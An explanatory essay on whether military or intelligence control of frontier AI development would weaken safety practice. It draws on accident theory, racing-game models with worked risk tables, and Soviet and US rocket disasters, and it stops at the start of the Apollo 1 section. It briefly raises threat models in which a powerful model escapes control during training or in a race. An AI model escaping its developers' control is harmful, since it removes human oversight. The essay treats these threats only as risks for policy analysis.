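# Would national-security control of AI development degrade safety practice?

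## The argument, the forms of state control and two theories of accidents

National-security control of AI development means that military, intelligence or other security bodies make or dictate decisions about how developers build, test or release AI systems. In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, but the government's role has grown as those models have become capable of advanced cyberattacks. Some people want that role to grow much further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

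Critics of national-security control of AI development worry that institutions organized for war give up safety for speed. Others answer that a disciplined state program can be safer than competing firms. Both sides cite the long history of missiles, reactors, pathogens and bombs.

### The argument and the reply

The case against security control has five steps:

1. Security bodies measure success against a rival.
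2. Urgency makes delay costly, because a month spent waiting is a month in which the rival may pull ahead.
3. Safety steps take time.
4. State control removes outside checks, such as regulators, foreign testers, journalists and employees free to speak.
5. So under security control safety practice declines.

Few people dispute the first premise. In January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum, which Singh (2026) examines in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, cites "the AI arms race" as the reason for building systems whose components the Pentagon can swap quickly enough "to maintain overmatch", the military's word for decisive superiority. The passage is about system architecture, not directly about safety, but it does show that the Pentagon judges its AI systems by comparison with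 its rivals'.

The second premise can hold even without a real arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but warns that the perception of one could lead states to cut corners on testing. Officials may also trade testing for speed unknowingly. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, traces overconfidence in the US armed forces to a "can-do" ethos, competition between the services, and program managers who misrepresent their prospects to win resources. A manager who has promised too much may reach the deadline with testing unfinished, without ever having decided to skip it.

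Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, disputes the third premise for military AI. It argues that testing that developers build in from the start catches faults early, saves rework and earns the trust of the operators who must use the system, and it cites Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory, as an example. The argument is fair for faults that surface early, but it applies less to a reviewer's order to stop work, which causes delay whenever anyone uses it. The time saved may also come only after the program's deadline.

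A 2026 case is a small, ambiguous example of the fourth premise. The White House cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British government's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute. An experienced outside tester therefore went without a model, though the request was for a delay so that another government tester could go first.

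The reply takes the same form:

1. Firms race too, for customers, capital and prestige.
2. A state can end the domestic race.
3. Command authority can enforce rules that firms merely promise to keep.
4. So safety practice under security control may hold steady or improve.

If the reply's first premise is right, the argument's first three premises describe companies about as well as armies, and the argument has to rest on the greater urgency of war and the loss of outside checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the reply's second premise some support. It points out that a halt would be simpler to coordinate among fewer developers, and that a national project that judged its own strategy too dangerous could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. However, ending a race at home may speed up the one abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an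 NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility that other states, afraid of what a national project would do to them, would respond by racing and take shortcuts on safety.

The same paper acknowledges that a national project may be the most secure of the alternatives, since a state can impose strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards. Those standards protect against theft and sabotage, but a well-guarded laboratory can still train a model that nobody has tested properly, so tight security is not enough to show that a project is safe. Under command authority, an official who can enforce a rule can usually also waive it, and whether officials enforce or waive rules under pressure has to be judged from the historical record.

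### Four forms of control

"State control" covers arrangements so different that the argument may hold for one and fail for another.

The weakest form of state control is procurement. An agency that buys AI can attach terms to the sale, but those terms apply only to what the supplier sells to the government. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, is partly a procurement measure. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If haste does harm under procurement, it does so mainly in the government's own use of AI, and the company's practice elsewhere can stay the same.

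Classified review before release goes further. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, created such a scheme. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

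This appears to add a tester without removing anyone, which would weaken the argument. But outsiders cannot judge the tests. The White House finalized its framework in August and had not published it a month later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The Congressional Research Service also noted that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

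Soft nationalization is an increase in state control over private AI companies through contracts, clearances, orders and access rules, without state ownership. In its stronger forms, officials might sit on company boards or approve large training runs. The formal relationship between the American government and AI companies is looser. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, under which they voluntarily accept audits and outside evaluations, and that the president spoke of "self-policing". But the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's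 *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

The libertarian Cato Institute, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that no fixed thresholds govern these powers and that officials need not publish their reasons. The suspension is evidence for both sides, because it is the kind of enforcement the reply depends on, but it came from an executive that answered to no independent reviewer. Soft nationalization also leaves the companies racing each other, so it could add military pressure to the existing commercial pressure.

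The strongest form is a centralized project, a single government-directed program that replaces a country's competing AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse outlines a legal route to it in the United States. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else by taking up the computing power it requires. It is disputed whether the act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts. Of the four forms, this is the only one that would end the domestic race outright, and probably the one in which outsiders would see the least.

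### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice means five things that an observer can check: testing before use, an independent reviewer who can stop work, accident reporting, protected dissent, and a margin for uncertainty. They apply to a shipyard or a vaccine trial as well as to an AI laboratory, and a program may do well on one and badly on another. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, describes fairly fully what all five would look like in a centralized project.

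Testing has to start before anyone outside the project uses an AI model, because thieves could steal a model that the developer runs only internally, and a sufficiently powerful one might escape control during training. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability, and after each fixed increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic progress. When she wrote, the threshold for new evaluations was a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

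Her independent reviewer would be a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over the training of new models. Existing arrangements fall well short of that. The small Commerce Department center that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money, but it would not make the center independent.

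Accident reporting includes near misses, and the report has to reach someone outside the team that had the accident. The NSA and two civilian agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in AI training and evaluation, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

Dissent is protected when employees can object without losing their careers. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, and a surrogate who speaks for the objector and preserves their anonymity. She also suggests loosening a whistleblower law that covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", so that it would be enough to reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

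A margin for uncertainty is the distance a program keeps from the point where it expects trouble. In her design, the project reports a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, and sets its thresholds very conservatively while the science of evaluation is immature. State ownership would not provide any of these features by itself, so somebody would have to write them into the project's design. She warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo does.

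### Normal accidents and high reliability

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents. Two schools of sociology disagree about how far good organization can prevent accidents.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, based on two properties of technical systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly on the last, with little slack in which to notice a fault and stop. People have time to work out what is wrong in a complex system if it is loosely coupled, and they can recognize a failure and follow a drill in a tightly coupled system if it is simple. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, whatever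 the operators do. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

The crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, fits the pattern. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot and unexpectedly returned the aircraft to full manual control. The junior pilot then pulled up until the plane stalled. The computerized safety overrides would have prevented this if they had stayed on. A small fault in one component had changed how several others behaved, and the crew had very little time to understand what had happened.

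Perrow also thought such systems were hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control, and an organization struggles to provide both at once. *Machine Failing* (2024) applies this debate to accidents involving military software, including warships' navigation software.

High-reliability theory began with studies of organizations that seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and others studied operations such as US aircraft carriers, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first and fund it, redundancy in equipment and people, authority that passes to whoever is closest to the problem, and continual training. Such organizations also learn from near misses and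 rehearse failures that have not yet happened. *High reliability organizations* (2019) leaves open whether these practices work consistently or whether the ideal is an illusion.

Redundancy shows how much hangs on the disagreement. Suppose that a safety device fails once in a thousand demands. Two such devices, if they are independent, fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a shared cause, say a common power supply or the same mistaken manual, disables both once in ten thousand demands. The probability that the pair fails is then roughly

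0.0001 + 0.001² ≈ 0.0001,

or about a hundred times the figure on paper, and a third device that shares the same weakness barely changes it. High-reliability theorists count the backup as protection. For Perrow it is also another part that can interact with the rest, and one that may tempt operators to run closer to the limit.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). For each claimed source of reliability, he worked out what each theory would predict and compared the predictions with the history of the US nuclear arsenal. High-reliability theory should have done well there, since the forces had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful. Robertson, in a review of the book, writes that Sagan "competitively tests" the theories against the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland, and uses later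 alerts to see whether anyone had learned from earlier errors. Sagan found near-accidents that persuaded him Perrow was closer to the truth.

Sagan also added politics to a theory that had been mostly about systems. In the abstract of a conference paper, also titled *Limits of safety*, he named three conditions that limit safety in nuclear organizations. Complexity means that added safety devices often bring hidden common failures, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to others. The third condition is the parochial interests of an organization's members, which constrain what it learns from its accidents. A unit that reports its own near miss may suffer for it. This part of Sagan's framework bears most directly on the argument's fourth premise, because an outside reviewer has less reason to protect the unit.

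Sagan's method makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because no accidental nuclear war occurred and a close call can be evidence of either working safeguards or good luck. Not everyone accepts the choice between the two schools, either. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the high-reliability findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and call for a systems approach to safety instead.

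Neither theory fully supports one side of the argument about AI. On Perrow's view, a sufficiently complex and tightly coupled AI project will have accidents under any owner, and state control makes matters worse to the extent that urgency removes slack. High-reliability theory favors the reply, and one of its main examples, the aircraft carrier, is military. But a carrier crew repeats similar operations many times and can learn from each, while a frontier laboratory keeps producing models with abilities that nobody has handled before.

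### Danzig's warning from inside

*Technology Roulette* (2018) is the fullest statement of the worry by a former defense official. Richard Danzig, once Secretary of the Navy, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has also consulted for US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, according to the University of Oxford's notice of his *Technology Roulette* seminar. Danzig accepts the military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that superiority is "not synonymous with security".

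Superiority helps deter attacks, but it can't deter accidents, because nobody intends them. The technologies involved (AI, synthetic biology, autonomous systems) are complex, opaque, novel and interactive, so we should expect them to produce accidents, unforeseen effects and openings for sabotage. New technologies also almost always spread, which multiplies the interactions and puts dangerous tools into more hands. Danzig concludes that the American national security establishment will a number of times "lose control of what it creates", and that nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

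Danzig expects little from the usual remedy of keeping a human "in the loop". The decision may reach the operator too late, or depend on what the machine has already concluded. Breaking Defense's article on the report describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet and killed both crewmen after its computer misidentified the aircraft as hostile. "We can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think," Danzig told the article's writer, Freedberg (2018). He recommends that the Pentagon design systems from the start to fail less destructively and recover sooner, plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for malice, and work with opponents on shared controls and agreed reporting of accidents.

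This supports the argument less than it seems to. Danzig compares the military with what safety would require, not with private firms, which would face the same opaque and interactive technologies. He even expects the countries that acquire American inventions to have safety standards "less ambitious and less well funded than ours". He has since pressed the Pentagon to move faster. His later paper on AI and cybersecurity is subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now", and he told ChinaTalk, in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the department has had its wake-up call and now needs "to get out of bed". Warning about accidents is compatible with urging speed, since slow adoption of cyber defenses is also dangerous. But an official who understands the risk of accidents well can still conclude that delay is the more pressing danger.

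## Racing against firms and racing against states

A government that took over its country's AI companies would end the commercial race at home, but it might intensify the race against other countries. The effect on safety would depend on how strongly each race pushes developers to skimp on precautions. Simple mathematical models of that pressure help show when a takeover would reduce or increase the danger.

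### How competition lowers safety

In an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and most later work on the subject cites it. The model has these parts:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c).** Each team's skill at building AI is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.
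- **Safety level (s).** Each team chooses a level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's successful AI at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

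The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is a team's capability and s is its safety level, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s, so the losers' precautions don't reduce it.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any capabilities. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because it expects s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. Against that gain of εse/µ stands an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, ε/n, which happens at s = µ/(en). So

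chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

The risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them, and falls when skill plays a greater role. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the reward for getting ahead stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners, while the strong ones don't need to. Adding teams then raises the risk if skill matters little, but lowers it if skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. If everybody's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it takes just enough precautions that the runner-up has no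 reason to cut corners. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

### A takeover in numbers

Take µ = 1 and four teams with enmity 0.4. Without information, en is 1.6 and the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5 percent. Now suppose that a government merges three of the teams into a national project, which leaves two teams, and that enmity rises. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

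| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, enmity 0.4 | 37.5% | 64% | 54% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, enmity 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving the number of teams helps unless enmity doubles. When teams know only their own capabilities, the takeover stops helping at an enmity of about 0.83. When they know everyone's, it stops helping at about 0.70, so a smaller increase in enmity cancels the benefit if rivals can watch each other closely.

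A takeover might also change what the teams know. If the companies had been open about their progress and the national projects kept theirs secret, the race would move from the last column to the middle one, and risk would rise from 54 to 58 percent even if enmity reached only 0.6. When skill counts for a lot, having fewer teams can increase the risk even if enmity stays the same. With µ = 3, enmity at 0.4 and teams that know only their own capabilities, going from four teams to two raises the risk from 5.8 to 7.3 percent.

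These inputs are invented, and nobody knows how to measure enmity. The model also gives every team the same enmity toward every rival, so it omits how a takeover could change the average. Suppose an American firm has an enmity of 0.2 toward each of two American competitors and 0.8 toward a Chinese one, for an average of 0.4. If a takeover merged the three American firms, their only rival would be the Chinese firm, and average enmity would double to 0.8 without any change in attitudes. In the no-information case, that increase is enough to cancel the gain from having fewer teams.

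### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note that compares these two futures without a formal model. It accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but suggests the improvement may be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could restrain several companies through regulation. The right comparison for a single project may therefore be several well-regulated firms.

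The effect on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development and so leave more time for caution later. But a longer lead may not be enough to improve safety. In the public-information case of the racing model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). If the merger doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.75.

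The lead might not grow, either. China could centralize its own development in response, and might do it faster. It could try harder to steal the project's models, or try to slow American work, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project.

The project might not use its lead to slow down. Forethought points out that if the government had centralized AI in order to beat China, slowing down at the critical moment could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead than the companies would have had. The racing model doesn't include this effect, because in it a leader with time to spare always uses that time for safety.

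According to the note, the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear, but the best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. Racing between the United States and China would also probably intensify, according to the note. One reason it gives is that, with no competing projects, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

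### Whether states have to race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. The authors grant both assumptions and draw three dangers from them:

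- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the data centers before the project is finished. If it can steal the research instead, the project's lead disappears.
- **Loss of control.** The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would dominate their own country too, and a race would mean building it fast, in secret and without public input.

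They also explain why a government might go ahead anyway. Suppose that American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. Officials who think domination by China would be as bad as human extinction will build it, because that is the smaller risk. In the racing model, these officials have an enmity of 1. Few companies would consider a competitor's success as bad as extinction, so this is a serious reason to expect a takeover to raise enmity. At an enmity of 1, two teams are more dangerous than the original four in every column of the table above.

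Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states can avoid the race, because they see it as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their argument works only if the racer gets the 2, but their table, read in the usual order, gives it to the other state.

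With those payoffs, a state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at p expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one in nine. This is why the paper argues that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If officials valued it at only 3, p would have to be above one half.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, show where the line between these situations might fall. Their model differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues in letting the harm of a disaster exceed the benefit of winning. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1. For two equally capable states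 in a winner-takes-all race with moderate technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give roughly the following:

- below C = 0.8, both states race;
- between 0.8 and 2.2, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause;
- above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 1.2. In practice, the outcome depends on the cost that officials perceive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also mean a low C, which favors racing.

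The three risks in their title are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. They expect a race to take time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They also observe that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders. This is a strong point against a government takeover of AI development, which would replace a race between firms that the government can regulate with a race between states that it can't.

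Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public behavior by China that suggests a race, despite President Trump's talk of "winning" AI. If they are right, an American national project intended to win a race could start one. They suggest sharing safety research even with rivals, as the United States did during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

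### Where the models are too simple

Some safety work makes an AI system more useful, though the racing model assumes that safety only slows a team down. A system that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to a customer or an army, for example, so a developer has reason to improve reliability in any race. The racing model fits better for precautions that bring the developer little benefit, such as delaying a release or pausing training for an outside review. A developer in a hurry is most tempted to skip these steps.

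Firms may also compete to look safe. Forethought lists three ways this could help: companies scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than competitors, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Such a "race to the top" would weaken the link between the number of firms and the risk, though it is unclear how far AI companies behave this way in practice. Customers can notice an unreliable chatbot, but they can't easily judge the danger of a model that a company uses only internally. A national project would lack even this limited incentive, so its government would have to supply another.

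A further simplification is that teams choose a level of safety but not a speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose their speed by deciding how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Applying the same rule on research spending to every lab would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, without limiting speed, would cut the chance only to 54 percent.

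The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario, and Gan adjusted the model so that racing labs would choose the assumed speed, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts. His results still help separate two parts of a takeover: a rule that binds every lab, and government ownership. The benefit comes from the rule, which a government could impose on domestic companies without owning them. One lab's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

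Secrecy also looks different when developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If their capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low and slow down out of self-interest alone when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

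Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's move. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, classifying a national project's progress would make mutual restraint harder, unless each government let the other check what it was building.

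## Political deadlines in missile and space programs

In the racing models, developers choose how fast to go or how careful to be, but in a government program a political leader often sets a date and leaves the engineers to fit the work to it. The date may be an anniversary or a rival's expected launch, so missing it damages someone's prestige. Early faults use up the spare time in the schedule. Managers then run tests in parallel or drop them, and technicians repair hazardous hardware in place without first making it safe, because that would take days. People who would normally ask for a delay find it harder to do so if a senior official has come to watch.

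The Nedelin disaster of 1960 followed this course almost exactly. Soyuz 1 and Apollo 1, both in 1967, followed it less closely.

### The Nedelin disaster

In 1960 the Soviet Union wanted an intercontinental missile that crews could keep ready for launch. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau built the R-16, using propellants that store well but are poisonous and corrosive and ignite on contact with each other. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet program, Yangel had recently replaced Sergei Korolev as Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's favorite rocket builder and was eager to show results.

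According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction from documents and memoirs, Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the strategic missile forces, hoped to give Khrushchev a successful first launch by November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The program did not need to launch by then. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) notes that the rocket designer Boris Chertok wrote that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule.

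Nedelin also chaired the commission that oversaw the tests. His deputies included Yangel and Konstantin Gerchik, the general in charge of the test range. The missile's customer, its designer and the head of the range were therefore reviewing their own project.

Crews fueled the missile on October 23. Safety rules required all but essential staff to leave, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Neither Gerchik nor the officer responsible for the tests felt able to enforce the rules in front of their superior. The launch team found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong membranes, which keep propellant out of the engine lines. Without them, the missile could stay fueled for only two days.

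By then, stopping would have meant losing the missile, because the team had no procedure for draining it and corrosion would have ruled out another launch attempt. Gerchik later claimed that his team proposed draining it anyway and that the leadership refused. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that nobody would get such a chance in a nuclear war.

On October 24 the technicians ran tests and launch preparations at the same time. After one test, somebody left a sequencer, which switches on the missile's systems in order, in its post-launch position. The crew had already powered up the onboard batteries and burst the second stage's membranes, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the engine.

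Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day. When the managers announced another 30-minute delay, he drove to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile. Gerchik recalled that when he asked him to move away, Nedelin replied that he was an officer like the rest. About half an hour before the planned launch, an operator turned the sequencer back to zero, which opened the valve. The second-stage engine fired into the full tanks below it while an estimated 250 people were around the missile.

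Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. According to Chertok, two of the colleagues with him hoped to talk him into postponing again. So some people still wanted to stop, but they apparently preferred to say so in private.

The investigators blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the missile. They found that resetting the sequencer before switching on the power would have prevented the fire. The flaw might have destroyed the missile under any schedule, but the hurry made a mistake with the sequencer more likely and kept people beside a fueled missile.

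Published death tolls for the explosion run from 54 to 300. An official list compiled within days names 74 people who died at the pad. Another 16 died later of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies outside the perimeter, for a total of 92. A state commission in 1994 counted only 78, because it included four later deaths instead of 16. On the fiftieth anniversary, the Russian space agency gave Chertok's figure of 126. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150 because the devastation prevented a certain count. Secrecy added to the confusion, as the Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and the Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989.

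### Soyuz 1

The Soyuz spacecraft was the basis of the Soviet plans to send people to the Moon. Its first three uncrewed tests all went badly, as Siddiqi recounts in the second part of his history for NASA:

- **November 1966.** Kosmos 133 lost most of its maneuvering propellant within 15 minutes of reaching orbit. On the way down it overshot Soviet territory, and its self-destruct charge blew it up.
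- **December 1966.** A launch aborted on the pad, and workers returned to the fueled rocket. The escape system then fired unexpectedly and set the rocket alight, killing one man. Engineers had tested that system three days earlier, but with the spacecraft's tanks empty.
- **February 1967.** Kosmos 140 came down in the Aral Sea with a hole in its base that would have killed a crew.

Vasily Mishin, who had taken over the design bureau after Korolev's death, asked the designers of each system whether it was ready for a crew, although an outsider would have expected another uncrewed flight next. Most said yes, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that engineers had not tested the strengthened heat shield enough.

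Soviet officials planned to launch two crewed ships a day apart, dock them, and have two cosmonauts crawl from one to the other. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for almost two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions, and the May Day holiday was approaching. The schedule had already affected the design. The hatch was barely wide enough for a cosmonaut in a spacesuit, but a larger one would have taken months, so officials moved the suits' backpacks to the waist.

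Siddiqi finds that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary who dealt with the space program, clearly applied political pressure. Mishin complained in 1990 about officials who did nothing but shout "Let's go, let's go!", but he denied that the pressure had led anyone to approve a system they doubted.

The diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who supervised the cosmonauts, suggests that people could have doubts and still approve the flight. In March he told a government commission that the tests had made everyone confident. A week before launch he wrote that he was not fully confident himself but saw no strong enough reason to object. Once a program has a date, doubters have to justify a delay, which is hard to do when all they have is a general unease.

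Vladimir Komarov took off alone on April 23, 1967. One solar panel failed to open, a sensor for orienting the ship failed, and power ran low. Most senior members of the commission immediately wanted to postpone the second launch. Mishin resisted for several more orbits, and then the commission unanimously canceled the launch. Komarov oriented the ship by hand for reentry, a procedure no cosmonaut had practiced. Then the main parachute jammed in its container. The reserve parachute opened beneath the drag parachute, which was still attached, and the reserve never filled with air. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometers per hour.

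Investigators concluded that a pressure difference had squeezed the main parachute against the walls of its container, an effect that four earlier drop tests had not revealed. Mishin still believed in 1990 that somebody had packed the parachute incorrectly. Another uncrewed flight might have exposed the fault, but that is far from certain, because it had not appeared when the December and February capsules came down. So the evidence that the program skipped a prudent test is much stronger than the evidence that the test would have saved Komarov.

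Later accounts are more dramatic. In one, Komarov screamed in rage as he fell, but Siddiqi rejects this. In another, his backup, Yuri Gagarin, helped compile a memo listing 203 faults, and Komarov flew a ship he knew was doomed so that Gagarin would not have to. That story depends heavily on what a former KGB officer recalled decades later, though Gagarin was certainly the backup and relayed instructions to Komarov from the ground during the flight. An engineer who emigrated in the 1970s said that the Communist Party had ordered the launch, and repeated a rumor that Mishin had objected. But Mishin and his deputies recommended the flight, and the chief designers all confirmed that they were ready.

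### Apollo 1

President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By 1965 the work was late and over budget. NASA sent a team under Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, to review North American Aviation, the command module contractor, because of the company's "continual failure" to make the required progress. Phillips gave his highly critical notes to the company's president. But James Webb, the head of NASA, was apparently unaware of the notes until after the Apollo 1 fire, according to NASA's introduction to them.

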